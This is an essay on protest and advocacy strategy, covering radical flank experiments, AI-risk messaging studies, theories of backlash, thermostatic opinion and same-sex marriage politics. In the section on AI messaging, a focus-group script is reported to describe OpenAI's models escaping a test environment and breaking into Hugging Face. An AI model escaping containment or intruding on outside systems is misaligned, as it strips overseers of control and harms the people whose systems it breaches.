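This result counts against the popular argument. Simpson and colleagues suspect that the public judges a group more by its actions than by its mission statement. But the comparison was not quite even, because participants rated the violent tactics 46 points more radical than the peaceful ones and the one-year demand only 26 points more radical than the 15-year one. A demand that seemed as radical as throwing bottles might have had some effect.

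The moderates' gain in popularity also apparently didn't increase support for their cause. In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics had no effect on broader attitudes, such as how likely participants were to eat less meat. In the climate experiment, the researchers found no sign that the tactics reduced support for climate policy. The Overton window is a range of policies, so a moderate organisation becoming more popular is not evidence that the window shifted.

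### Telling the factions apart

The experiments made the factions easy to tell apart, since participants read about two groups with different names, one straight after the other, and nobody tried to confuse them. The researchers acknowledge that this favours a contrast effect. With a longer gap between the descriptions, people might judge the moderates partly by their impression of the radicals. In real politics, a movement's opponents also work hard to present it as a single group, and moderates may have to disown the radicals to be seen as separate. Even the climate experiment found a trace of guilt by association. After the researchers controlled for how much support participants thought the moderates had among other people, the remaining effect of the radical tactics was negative.

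Two of the same researchers, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer, had earlier found what looks like the opposite result. With Chloe Kovacheff, they ran six experiments on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Extreme protest made people identify less with the cause, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. The abstract of *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* adds that support for the cause fell as a result. The findings are compatible if people who see only a movement's extreme protesters assume the whole movement is like them, while people who also read about a moderate group can reject the extreme protesters and still support the moderates.

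The abstract counts inflammatory rhetoric as an extreme tactic, along with blocking traffic and damaging property. The wording of a demand can therefore do harm even when the demand itself does not. For example, a group that calls for a ban on superintelligence is making a demand, but it would be using an extreme tactic if it called AI researchers murderers.

A radical flank may mostly shift support among people who already sympathise with the movement. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, in *The Radical Flank*, had participants read fictional newspaper articles about a British campaign against cuts to a university's sustainable catering (485 participants) or an American movement against fracking (455). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the British experiment. In the American one, it instead lowered support for the radicals, and participants who sympathised with the cause reacted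 more strongly to the tactics.

### Evidence from real campaigns

Researchers looked for the effect outside an experiment when Just Stop Oil activists disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. Social Change Lab, a British group that researches protest movements, surveyed 1,415 people before and after the disruption, and Ostarek and colleagues published the study in *Nature Sustainability* in 2024. The team's earlier post, *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups*, reports that people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support Friends of the Earth, a more moderate group, and to identify with it more. Chance alone would produce associations that strong less than one time in a hundred.

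A bigger worry than chance is that the UN climate summit COP27 took place at the same time. The researchers think it explains most of a rise in support for climate policies between the surveys. Someone who began following climate news that month could have heard more about Just Stop Oil and warmed to Friends of the Earth without either causing the other. A discussion under *Disruptive climate protests in the UK didn't lead to a loss*, which concerns Just Stop Oil surveys, raises the related possibility that the people most likely to hear of the group already care about the climate and are readier to move further in that direction. Social Change Lab also has some stake in the answer, since its founder worked extensively with the disruptive climate group Extinction Rebellion, according to the Lab's funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*.

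The evidence is stronger that disruptive protest makes people dislike the protesters but leaves support for their cause roughly unchanged. In the last of three surveys that Waging Nonviolence (2022) describes, only 18.1 percent of respondents supported Just Stop Oil's protests, but support for the policies it wanted had not fallen. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports a similar result from two Australian studies by Jarren Nylund and colleagues, one of them with 178 psychology students. Extreme protest put people off the activists, but the researchers found no evidence that it put them off the climate movement. For *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt's team drew 100 articles at random from all mainstream British news reports on such protests over two years and showed them to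 a fairly representative sample of adults. The preliminary results on environmental attitudes are mixed but mostly positive.

The idea of a radical flank effect comes from research on the American civil rights movement. Herbert Haines (1984), as summarised by Waging Nonviolence, tracked donations to seven civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970. Outside money for the moderate groups rose steeply in the later 1960s, as riots spread and other parts of the movement became more radical. Haines concluded that the radicals had made white donors keener to fund the moderates. The timing fits his conclusion but doesn't prove it. Simpson and colleagues point out that a flank may turn to radical tactics because a moderate faction is already winning more attention and support.

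Many white voters moved the other way in those same years. Omar Wasow's *Agenda Seeding* (2020) compared how counties voted with the black-led protests near them between 1960 and 1972. In counties close to nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percent. Wasow used rainfall in the weeks after Martin Luther King's assassination to isolate the effect of violent protest on the 1968 election. Rain keeps people off the streets, but there is no obvious reason it would otherwise change how a county votes seven months later. He estimated that violent protests shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percent, and that this probably tipped the election to Richard Nixon. The range is wide, and the method fails if rainier places differed politically in ways he didn't account for, but it is better evidence of cause than donation totals are.

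Haines and Wasow can both be right, because they studied different people with different options. Foundations that feared more riots could give money to the Urban League, while white voters with the same fear could vote for Nixon. This suggests that a frightening radical flank is more useful to moderates who depend on donors or negotiate with officials than to those who need to win an election. The degree of threat probably matters too. Participants in the experiments read about strangers throwing bottles at oil workers' cars, which is much less threatening than watching a city burn on television.

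### Blunt and modest warnings about AI

Advocates of AI safety face a similar choice, though it is far more about demands and messages than tactics. *AI in on the march* (Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel, 2025) describes civil society groups as divided between those that work on immediate harms and those that prioritize extinction risk. Even people who take extinction risk seriously disagree about whether to make it their main message.

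In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares, co-author with Eliezer Yudkowsky of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people should state the danger as they see it. He thinks listeners will believe them, which is closer to Joseph Lehman's idea that windows move through persuasion than to a radical flank effect. He also thinks a modest proposal can make a warning less credible. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that, as he describes it, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The legislature weakened the bill before passing it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to mention extinction explicitly and ask for strong, enforceable rules. He thinks politicians saw the bill as an attempt to regulate a normal industry, because people who expected everyone to die would ask for more than annual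 reports.

A friend of Soares who helped write the bill drew the opposite lesson, that the bill was slightly too controversial and a weaker version might have passed. Soares concedes that the veto fits both views, but he puts more weight on the praise his book received before publication. He thinks he and Yudkowsky approached only seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. The response was much stronger than he had expected.

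The endorsements of Soares's book are encouraging for his side, but they are weaker evidence than he suggests. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and several of the famous endorsers came through personal connections. Praising a book also doesn't commit anyone to its policies. Some members of Congress praised it privately but would not do so in public, which could be preference falsification or could mean the private praise was just politeness. Soares's friend was impressed by the endorsements but noted that what works in 2025 might not have worked in 2023.

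Soares's advice is easiest to defend as advice against concealment. By courage he means saying what you think the real problem is, which he says can be done politely. He objects to people who believe the danger from superintelligence is large but talk only about terrorists, or who ask others to worry about a tiny chance of disaster. One commenter doesn't believe that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, but agrees that people should state their own concerns without embarrassment. Another warns that listeners dislike it when a speaker treats a contentious claim as obvious, because it suggests the speaker hasn't noticed that they disagree. Soares accepted most of this.

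If the result of the climate experiment carries over to AI, a call to ban superintelligence will do little to help a safety-reporting bill just by making the bill look moderate. To help, the call would have to persuade people, or at least get them to pay attention.

### Extinction against concrete harms

Messages about the risk of human extinction from AI can change what people believe. *Paper summary*, a report on ten small surveys of 500 Americans and Dutch people in total, found that media items could raise people's estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century. Such messages also don't seem to distract people from other problems. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that the messages raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about immediate harms. The dispute is about whether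 people who hear these messages act on them.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of catastrophe mostly won't work, because people avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no counterpart in their own lives. To find out which messages would work better, the team surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each respondent answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time. A typical respondent therefore saw each message three or four times.

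Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. The method is good at separating messages that people would all rate highly if asked about them one at a time. But because it compares messages with each other, some theme has to come last, even if all 18 messages move people. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single message could strongly affect its average. Without one badly received line about an AI therapist, mental health would have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often.

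The test doesn't show which psychological reason, if any, is responsible. Avoidance of death looks like the weakest, because Trippenbach and colleagues themselves count *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, as a success in mobilising the public. They reply that viewers then could think of real cities that had been destroyed, and many had lived through the Second World War. But that means people can respond to a warning of mass death when it resembles something that has happened. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a similar finding, that stories about AI harming an identifiable person raised concern significantly more than statistical ones, but extinction has no individual victims to describe yet.

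Social Change Lab's trial of March 2026 is larger and better designed. The Lab registered its plan in advance and randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI, then measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest score. These scores are positions on a scale, not percentages of people. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

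The two studies had similar results for extinction but not for jobs, which ranked first in the American test and well below the environment in the British one. This may be because the American test had no environmental theme and had people compare messages, while people in the British trial said what they would do. Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups suggest another reason. Participants cared a great deal about their jobs but tended to think retraining was their own responsibility, so they rarely connected the problem to politics.

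### What willingness to act measures

Because the Lab assigned the reading at random, its trial is good evidence that the choice of harm affects how willing people feel to act just after reading. It is weaker evidence about what they do later, since saying that one would write to a politician takes no effort, and even a real signature takes only a few seconds for someone already filling in a survey. Before the trial, the Lab's proposal on Manifund listed the possibility that messages that work in controlled settings would fail to produce real mobilisation.

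An average can also hide a message's effect on the few people who matter most to a movement. If a message about extinction doesn't move most readers but turns one in a hundred into a full-time campaigner, it would score badly and still be worth using. The trial also doesn't measure persuasion of officials, who were much of the audience Soares had in mind. He could be right that a senator responds well to a frank account of the danger, even if the same account works poorly in a leaflet.

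People who are willing to act over one harm don't necessarily support policies against another. Someone who campaigns against a data centre because of its water use may be satisfied if the company builds it elsewhere.

Events can also change the ranking. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions to a script. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moving to catastrophe and finally to regulation. The July script supported its section on catastrophe with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, the firm replaced them with an account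 of how OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment that summer and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had never heard of the incident, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

Engagious gives no sample sizes, and the August script differed in other ways too, so the size of the effect is unknown. The result fits the idea that a warning needs a real example to be persuasive. The American message test and the British trial both took place before the Hugging Face break-in, so warnings about extinction might do better if either were repeated.

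Participants in the July groups supported all six policies they heard about, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch". A campaigner who wants only those things can probably campaign without mentioning extinction. None of the six was a ban on superintelligence, however, and worries about jobs or children seem unlikely to lead a voter to support one. Campaigners who want a ban will eventually have to convince people that superintelligence is dangerous enough to justify it.

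## What counts as backlash

A movement can lose support because its tactics put people off, or meet resistance because it is winning. Journalists call almost any such resistance a backlash, from a week of bad headlines to a campaign of violence. Scholars haven't agreed on a definition either, and Speyer, in *Backlash*, thinks this limits how much the concept can explain. The definition matters here because different kinds of resistance end for different reasons, and some persist almost indefinitely.

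### Three definitions

In everyday American usage, backlash means a conservative reaction to progressive change. In *Toward a Theory of Backlash*, Mansbridge and Shames (2008) define it by power instead of ideology. They argue that backlash occurs when people who are losing power resist the change that threatens it, and they suggest limiting the term to uses of coercive power and excluding genuine persuasion. An employer's threat to sack women who campaign for a feminist law would then count as backlash, but an essay that talks readers out of supporting the law would not. This distinction is harder to apply in a legislature, where the people who repeal a law may have persuaded a majority and still coerce everyone else.

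Alter and Zürn set three conditions for backlash in *Conceptualising backlash politics* (2020). The people resisting must want to return to an earlier social condition. Their goals or tactics must be extraordinary, meaning that they challenge the accepted ways of doing politics. Finally, their cause must have entered mainstream public debate. In the concluding article of the same journal issue, *Theorizing Backlash Politics* (2020), Zürn and Alter stress that backlash is more than protest with a regressive aim.

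The political scientist Eric Patashnik gives the broadest of the three definitions in *Countermobilization* (2023). In a review of the book, SoRelle (2025) describes his idea of backlash as notable resistance to a policy change that threatens the political equilibrium. The resistance can come from voters, interest groups or policymakers, on the left or the right, and can involve ordinary tactics.

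All three definitions cover what happened in the American South after the Civil War. Formerly enslaved men began to vote, and white Southerners who were losing power used violence and then new voting rules to take it back. In the 1990s, patients organised against managed-care health plans, which held down costs by restricting treatment. Patashnik counts this as a backlash, but Alter and Zürn probably would not, because complaining to a legislator is an ordinary tactic. Under Mansbridge and Shames's definition, it depends on whether the patients had been losing power or only benefits.

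Patashnik's definition is the most useful for explaining why movements lose what they have won, since a lobby that gets a law repealed through routine committee work undoes it as thoroughly as a mob would. But it may be too narrow, because it requires people to notice the resistance. Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez (2026), in *Backlash Against Rights*, describe a "veiled" backlash, in which officials hostile to a right weaken it from inside a government agency through many small steps that look like normal legal work. A movement could lose much of a gain this way before any newspaper reported a backlash.

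### Motives, means and opportunities

Patashnik argues that a backlash needs motives, means and opportunities. In the Trending Globally podcast interview *How backlash came to define American politics* (2024), he explains that people have a motive when a policy imposes costs on their region or on an organised group they belong to. They also have a motive when the policy seems to reward people they consider undeserving, or threatens values and institutions they are attached to. The motive therefore depends heavily on how lawmakers design the policy. Means are the money and political knowledge people need to act on a grievance. Opportunities depend on whether other groups and politicians expect to gain by taking up the complaint. SoRelle adds that the American system offers many opportunities, because opponents who fail with one set of policymakers can look for more receptive ones elsewhere.

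The Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law of 2010, met all three conditions. It required people to have insurance or pay a penalty, and its new standards led insurers to cancel some existing plans. Many of the people it affected, such as doctors and the elderly, were already well organised. The Republican Party opposed the law as a bloc and saw a chance to win votes by attacking it.

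Patashnik also studied policies that did not provoke a backlash, so his book is a better test of the theory than a collection of famous fights would be. One such policy was the government's rescue of failed savings and loan associations, a type of mortgage lender. The Wall Street bailouts during the 2008 financial crisis did provoke a backlash, but both policies used public money, so a cost to taxpayers can't be enough by itself. The theory's weakness is that its three conditions are much easier to find after a backlash than to use in predicting one. Nearly every important policy leaves someone worse off, and many of the losers have some organisation and some allies in politics.

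To see how common backlash has been, Patashnik and his research assistants collected more than 2,000 *New York Times* articles about backlash episodes from 1960 to 2019. The number of articles peaked at 171 in 1964, and the highest count in recent decades was 102, in 2017. In the 1960s, the articles were mostly about civil rights. By the 2010s, they covered almost every area of domestic policy, including health care, trade and immigration. Patashnik thinks backlash may be no more intense today than in the 1960s, but that it has spread to more areas of policy. He gives three reasons: the parties are further apart, social change has left some Americans feeling like strangers in their own country, and a larger federal government affects more groups.

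Most of the backlash in the articles came from conservatives. Patashnik argues that this is because most attempts to change policy expand what government does, so objections usually come from the right. He expects more backlash from the left as conservatives change more policies, and he already counts labour unions' resistance to the North American Free Trade Agreement as a backlash.

The count is limited because it depends on how reporters use the word "backlash." If they came to apply it more loosely after the 1960s, articles would mention backlash on new issues even if resistance had not spread to them. And if reporters follow everyday usage, they will apply the word more readily to conservatives than to liberals who do the same thing. The dataset is decent evidence that Americans now fight over more kinds of policy than they did in 1964, but weaker evidence of how much more backlash comes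 from the right than from the left.

### Status loss

SoRelle admires Patashnik's book but asks whether its definition of backlash includes ordinary politics. Several older theories already predict that people will organise when a policy imposes concentrated costs on them or gives them concentrated benefits. She doesn't see what we learn by applying the term "backlash" to the managed-care patients or to interest groups that mobilise to avoid losing money.

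SoRelle proposes reserving the word "backlash" for resistance to a real or perceived loss of status. Her clearest example is the conservative campaign in North Carolina against legislation to protect transgender people from discrimination. The campaigners would not have had to pay anything or give up any benefit if another group gained these protections, so theories about costs and benefits can't easily explain why they mobilised. SoRelle argues that they felt they were losing status. Some cases involve a loss of both money and status, such as the US tax authority's denial of tax exemptions to private religious schools.

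Her distinction is real, and it is useful because a government can compensate people for lost income but has no obvious way to compensate them for lost standing. Status loss is very hard to observe, though. Campaigners rarely say they are defending their place in society. They talk about safety, fairness or faith, so an analyst who attributes their resistance to status is claiming to know their motives better than they do. Restricting "backlash" to resistance to status loss would also exclude industries that fight a new regulation to protect their profits, and these are often the opponents with the most money. It seems better to treat resistance to status loss as one type of backlash.

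### Disagreement and countermovements

A backlash occurs when a change, or the threat of one, provokes new resistance or makes existing opponents more active. If people opposed a law before it passed and still oppose it, their continued opposition alone does not count. Showing that a backlash occurred requires some idea of what opponents would have done otherwise, which most claims of backlash leave out.

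Following earlier work on international courts, Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez instead distinguish backlash from "pushback." Opponents are pushing back when they use the established channels, for example by appealing a court's ruling. It becomes backlash only when they attack the channels themselves, for example by trying to strip the court of its powers. This distinction is useful for judging how much danger an institution is in, but less useful for judging whether a gain will last, because a successful appeal can overturn the ruling completely.

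A countermovement is a set of people and organisations, not a reaction. As Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez summarise it, David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg's 1996 article describes countermovements as networks that, like movements, make claims on the state and compete for public opinion and press attention. They react to their opponents' successes and often copy their methods. In Latin America, for example, conservative groups that oppose abortion have adopted the language of human rights, and relatives of people accused of human rights crimes have campaigned against the trials under the slogan "Never Again".

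A countermovement can lead a backlash, but either can exist without the other. People may vote out a government over a new tax without joining any movement. A countermovement may survive for decades after the decision that provoked it, raising money and training lawyers even when little is changing.

### A loaded word

Calling opponents' resistance a backlash can prejudge who is right. The word suggests a reflex more than an argument, and it lets a movement treat every objection as a sign of success. Some definitions include this judgement. Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez define backlash against rights as a reaction to a progressive development. That would exclude Americans who mobilised to restore abortion rights after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, although they too were trying to reverse a change. Patashnik would include them.

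Even "retrograde", Alter and Zürn's term for the aim of returning to an earlier condition, sounds like a criticism, though it needn't be one. Opponents of Prohibition had that aim, and many of them openly broke the law, but few people now think they were on the wrong side. Resistance to a change doesn't show whether the change was a good idea, and people who resist a harmful policy are doing what voters in a democracy are supposed to do.

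### The public as thermostat

Opinion can also turn against a policy without any organised resistance, and even without anyone changing their mind about what they ultimately want. Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, explains this with a simple formula:

R = P* − P

P is the actual level of some policy, such as spending on defence. P* is the level the public prefers, which Wlezien takes to be the median person's preferred level. R, the relative preference, is how much more or less people want than they are getting. Polls nearly always measure R, because they ask whether the government should do more or less. If policy rises and the preferred level stays the same, R falls.

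Suppose five voters want their government to spend $60 billion, $80 billion, $100 billion, $120 billion and $140 billion, respectively, on defence. The median is $100 billion. The table shows what happens as actual spending rises.

| Actual spending (P) | Preferred level (P*) | R | Voters who want more | Voters who want less |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $70 billion | $100 billion | +30 | 4 | 1 |
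| $90 billion | $100 billion | +10 | 3 | 2 |
| $110 billion | $100 billion | −10 | 2 | 3 |

A four-to-one majority for more spending has become a majority for less, though all five voters want what they wanted at the start. If the government cuts spending back to $90 billion, the majority for more will return. Support for a further increase also falls when spending rises from $70 billion to $90 billion, but only because the public has received most of what it asked for. A campaigner who looked only at the poll at $90 billion might think the cause was in trouble.

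Wlezien tested the model on American surveys that asked whether the government was spending too much, too little or about the right amount. He measured net support for more spending as the percentage who said "too little" minus the percentage who said "too much". Between 1977 and 1991, each 1 percent real increase in defence appropriations lowered net support for more defence spending by about 2.7 points, after controlling for how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union. The exact figure is uncertain because he had only 15 years of data, but the result held when he left out 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases.

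The public responded much less to social spending. A 1 percent increase in the total lowered net support by about 0.18 points, and people mostly did not react to changes in individual programmes, except welfare. Wlezien attributes this to how little they hear about individual budgets. Later work by Wlezien and Stuart Soroka, described in the Niskanen Center's *How does the public move right when policy moves left?*, found that television and newspapers give people a good signal of the general direction of policy. So the thermostat should work best on prominent issues. Fierce resistance to an obscure law soon after it passes is more likely to come from the organised groups that noticed it.

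One weakness of the formula is that researchers can rarely observe P* and have to estimate it from other things, such as the state of the economy. P* also changes over time. *What moves (spending) mood?* (Van Hauwaert, Wlezien and Carlin, 2025) studied social spending from 1976 to 2019 and found that Americans wanted more of it as the economy grew. It also found that people respond to the president's party as well as to spending. At the same level of spending, net support for more social spending was about three points lower under a Democratic president than under a Republican one.

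### Immigration since 2020

American opinion on immigration seems to behave like a thermostat. Gallup asks whether immigration should be "kept at its present level, increased or decreased", so the answers measure R. It also asks whether immigration is a good or a bad thing for the country. The figures below come from the full trends that Gallup (2026) published with its June poll.

| Year | Want immigration decreased | Want it kept at present level | Want it increased | Say it is a good thing |
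| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 28% | 36% | 34% | 77% |
| 2021 | 31% | 35% | 33% | 75% |
| 2022 | 38% | 31% | 27% | 70% |
| 2023 | 41% | 31% | 26% | 68% |
| 2024 | 55% | 25% | 16% | 64% |
| 2025 | 30% | 38% | 26% | 79% |
| 2026 | 29% | 35% | 31% | 73% |

In 2020, near the end of Donald Trump's first term, more people wanted immigration increased than decreased for the first time in the poll series. That trend ended after he lost the election, according to Good Authority's *Why Americans have reversed their thinking on immigration*. Illegal border crossings then surged under Joe Biden, and the share wanting less immigration nearly doubled. Brookings' *Americans are changing their minds about Trump's immigration policies* calls this "a massive public backlash". But crossings fell sharply after Trump returned to office, and within a year the share wanting less immigration had dropped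 by 25 points. The one-point change since then is well within the poll's margin of error. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Most Americans Disagree with Trump and the Republican Base on Immigration Policies* reports a similar turn in views on legal immigration, with the share who wanted it increased or kept at its present level rising from 66 percent in 2024 to 77 percent in 2025.

Support for enforcement fell as the government did more of it. The share of Americans who favoured hiring significantly more Border Patrol agents was 76 percent in 2024, 59 percent in 2025 and 49 percent in 2026.

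The thermostat is probably only part of the explanation. If people's underlying views had stayed fixed, the share calling immigration a good thing should have stayed roughly level, but it fell by 13 points between 2020 and 2024 and then rose by 15. Some respondents may have been thinking of conditions at the border that year, since the question asks about immigration "today". Others presumably changed their minds for a while.

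Party loyalty played a part too. Gallup's *Surge in U.S. Concern About Immigration Has Abated* reports that between 2024 and 2025 the share wanting less immigration fell by 40 points among Republicans, 21 among independents and 12 among Democrats. Republicans had the most reason to trust that Trump was dealing with the problem, which Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* offers as one explanation for their swing, along with the fall in illegal immigration and changes in what politicians were saying. The polls can't show whether Republicans were following their leaders' cues or reacting to the border, because either would produce much the same numbers. Still, all three groups moved in the same direction, as the thermostatic model predicts when policy changes visibly.

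### Swings that fade and campaigns that persist

A thermostatic swing fades when policy moves back toward what the public wants. A quarter of Americans stopped asking for less immigration without needing a campaign to persuade them. The right can face the same swing, since voters who wanted tougher enforcement in 2024 may decide they have had enough.

An organised backlash has no such automatic end. Its leaders have staff, donors and a reputation for fighting, and a partial concession may encourage them to ask for more. Patashnik points out that political parties are very good at prolonging fights over legislation, and opponents of the Affordable Care Act kept theirs up for about a decade. Alter and Zürn think a backlash can peter out, create a lasting new division in politics, or succeed in restoring the earlier condition.

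A movement that mistakes a thermostatic swing for a mass rejection of its goals may abandon a policy that most people would have accepted at a slightly lower level. If it mistakes an organised campaign for a passing mood, it may wait for opponents to lose interest while they take over committees and file lawsuits. It can't tell which it faces from polls alone, especially if respondents can only say whether they want "more" or "less" of a policy. It helps to ask people how much of the policy they want, and to check whether opponents are founding organisations and raising money.

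A shift in public opinion and organised opposition often occur together. When the public thinks a policy has gone too far, organised opponents have the opportunity that, in Patashnik's theory, they need. If they use it to win an election or repeal a law, the result can last long after public opinion has swung back.

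## Whether backlash comes from the public or from organised elites

When public anger and organised opposition appear together, it is hard to tell which is causing the backlash. Voters may turn against a cause and politicians may follow, or leaders who always opposed it may stir up people who already agreed with them, and the headlines would look much the same. Most research that tries to separate these explanations is about gay rights in the United States, where courts changed the law on known dates and pollsters had been asking about the subject for years.

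### What each account predicts

Most people who warn of backlash mean mass opinion backlash, in which a change turns the public sharply and lastingly against a cause. In *Elite Mobilization* (2020), the political scientists Benjamin Bishin, Thomas Hayes and colleagues doubt that this happens often. They propose elite-led mobilization instead, in which leaders and organisations activate existing opposition.

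The "elites" here range from billionaire donors and the heads of national organisations to pastors who preach against a ballot measure. They want to stop gay people from gaining full acceptance, but they also need money, members and access to politicians. A court ruling in favour of gay rights helps them get all three, because they can tell supporters that the threat is immediate.

| Evidence | If the public turned against the cause | If leaders activated existing opponents |
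| --- | --- | --- |
| Opinion polls | Support falls and stays down | Support barely changes |
| Donations | Many small gifts, mostly local | A few large gifts, often from elsewhere |
| Changes in voting | Among many kinds of people | Mainly among the groups that leaders target |

Bishin and colleagues use "backlash" only for a change in public opinion. When they report no backlash, they mean they found no such change, though opponents may still have fought back. The public and elite accounts can also both be partly true of the same event, since leaders may change some minds while mobilising people who were already opposed.

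### The same-sex marriage experiments

Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2016), in *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes*, tested directly for mass opinion backlash. They recruited 2,402 people through Mechanical Turk in 2013, shortly before the Supreme Court heard two cases on same-sex marriage. Each person read one of four invented news stories, assigned at random. Two reported that Oregon had legalised same-sex marriage, one through a court and the other through the state's legislature. A third described a gay pride parade, and the fourth, used as the comparison, was about gun control.

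Participants then rated how warmly they felt towards gay men and lesbians on a 100-point scale, and said whether they supported same-sex marriage and how much the issue mattered to them. None of the gay rights stories made people more hostile than the gun control story did, and it made no difference whether judges or legislators had changed the law. The researchers also found no backlash among the people they thought most likely to react badly, including evangelical Christians, people who worry a lot about threats, and people who strongly favour social hierarchy.

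A made-up ruling in Oregon may not have felt very threatening, so the researchers also studied reactions to real events. Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2013), in *Should We Fear Opinion Backlash on Gay Marriage?*, report that people surveyed after the Supreme Court hearings felt slightly warmer towards gay people than those surveyed before. In June 2013, the Court cleared the way for same-sex marriage in California and struck down the core of a federal law against recognising such marriages. The researchers gave the gun control version of the survey to a new sample over the next three days and found no difference in warmth, in support for same-sex marriage or in how strongly people felt about it.

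This is good evidence against an immediate surge of hostility but much weaker evidence against a slow one, because three days is too short for people to see a law's effects or for politicians to start attacking it. Short experiments also seldom detect people moving away from a message they dislike. *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020) reports three more survey experiments that found no such reaction, even under conditions that should have favoured one.

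Comparing surveys from before and after an event can detect a backlash. Turnbull-Dugarte (2020), in *Homonegative attitudes after Obergefell v. Hodges*, found that Israelis became more hostile to homosexuality on hearing that the US Supreme Court had legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in 2015, though the ruling had no force in Israel. In the United States, Flores and Barclay, in *Backlash, Consensus, Legitimacy, or Polarization*, surveyed the same people before and after the Supreme Court's 2013 rulings on same-sex marriage. According to the Williams Institute's *The Effect of Same-Sex Marriage Policy on Mass Attitudes* (2016), they found no large or long-lasting negative reaction among the general public.

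### Iowa's judges

If public opinion did not turn against gay rights, something else must explain why they so often met fierce resistance. Bishin and colleagues chose Iowa as a hard test of their explanation because journalists treated it as a textbook backlash. In April 2009, the state's Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage, which only about 27 percent of Iowans supported. In November 2010, three of the justices faced a retention election, a yes-or-no vote on whether a judge stays in office. All three lost, with about 54 percent voting to remove them. No Iowa justice had lost such a vote in the 48 years the state had held them.

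Bob Vander Plaats, who had just lost the Republican primary for governor, launched the campaign against the justices 16 months after the ruling. Almost none of its funding came from Iowans.

| Campaign in Iowa, 2010 | Donors | Average donation | Share from within Iowa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Against the three justices | 6 | about $165,000 | 1% |
| Roxanne Conlin, challenger for the US Senate | 1,623 | $2,251 | 60% |
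| Terry Branstad, challenger for governor | 13,995 | $630 | 76% |

More than 100 pastors preached against the justices on the three Sundays before the election. Advertisements and automated calls told religious conservatives to turn over their ballots, because the retention vote was on the back. About 39 percent of the people who voted for governor in 2002 skipped the vote on Justice Michael Streit, but only about 13 percent did in 2010. The drop was larger in counties with more evangelicals, and so was the fall in support for the justices, even after the researchers accounted for each county's 2008 vote on Barack Obama. Meanwhile, support for same-sex marriage in Iowa rose to about 36 percent by March 2011.

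So Iowans did not turn against same-sex marriage, which rules out mass opinion backlash as Bishin and colleagues define it. It is less clear how much the elites achieved. The donations show who paid for the advertisements but don't explain why voters agreed with them. Barely a quarter of the state supported the ruling, so it could have angered a majority without changing anyone's mind. The researchers' regression implies that the share of people skipping the vote on the justices would have fallen by about 18 points even in a county with no evangelicals. Some of those extra voters must have wanted to keep the justices, but interest clearly spread well beyond the churches.

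Money and organisation were also not enough in 2012, when opponents tried to remove another justice, David Wiggins, over the same issue. They raised more than they had per justice in 2010, and this time most of the money came from Iowa, but he kept his seat with 54.5 percent of the vote. Iowans had become more accepting of same-sex marriage by then, which suggests that the elites needed a public already on their side, though a presidential election also brings out different voters.

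### Evidence that laws change minds for the worse

The strongest evidence for mass opinion backlash comes from comparing states. In *Laws, Beliefs, and Backlash*, Brian Wheaton (2022) studied state Equal Rights Amendments, which declared men and women equal under a state's constitution. States adopted them in different years, so he could compare changes in opinion in states that had just passed one with changes over the same period in states that had not. In national surveys, people rated their belief in women's equality on a seven-point scale. After an amendment passed, the share of men on the side of equality fell by about 15 percentage points relative to men elsewhere. Women's views did not change significantly. Beforehand, 56 percent of men were on the side of equality, according to the UCLA Anderson Review's *Do Social Laws Always Cause a Backlash?*, so the effect is very large.

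Wheaton explains this with a model in which people care about the values of those around them, especially their children. A father who believes in traditional roles can put less effort into teaching them while the law and his neighbours' views support them. Once the law conflicts with his beliefs, he has to teach them harder at home. The model also predicts that a supporter of equality will make less effort after a win and rely partly on the law to spread those values. In the data, liberals and conservatives moved away from the amendments by similar amounts, and men with children moved more than men without. If the model is right, some of what Wheaton calls backlash is supporters making less effort, which should worry a movement less than new opponents would.

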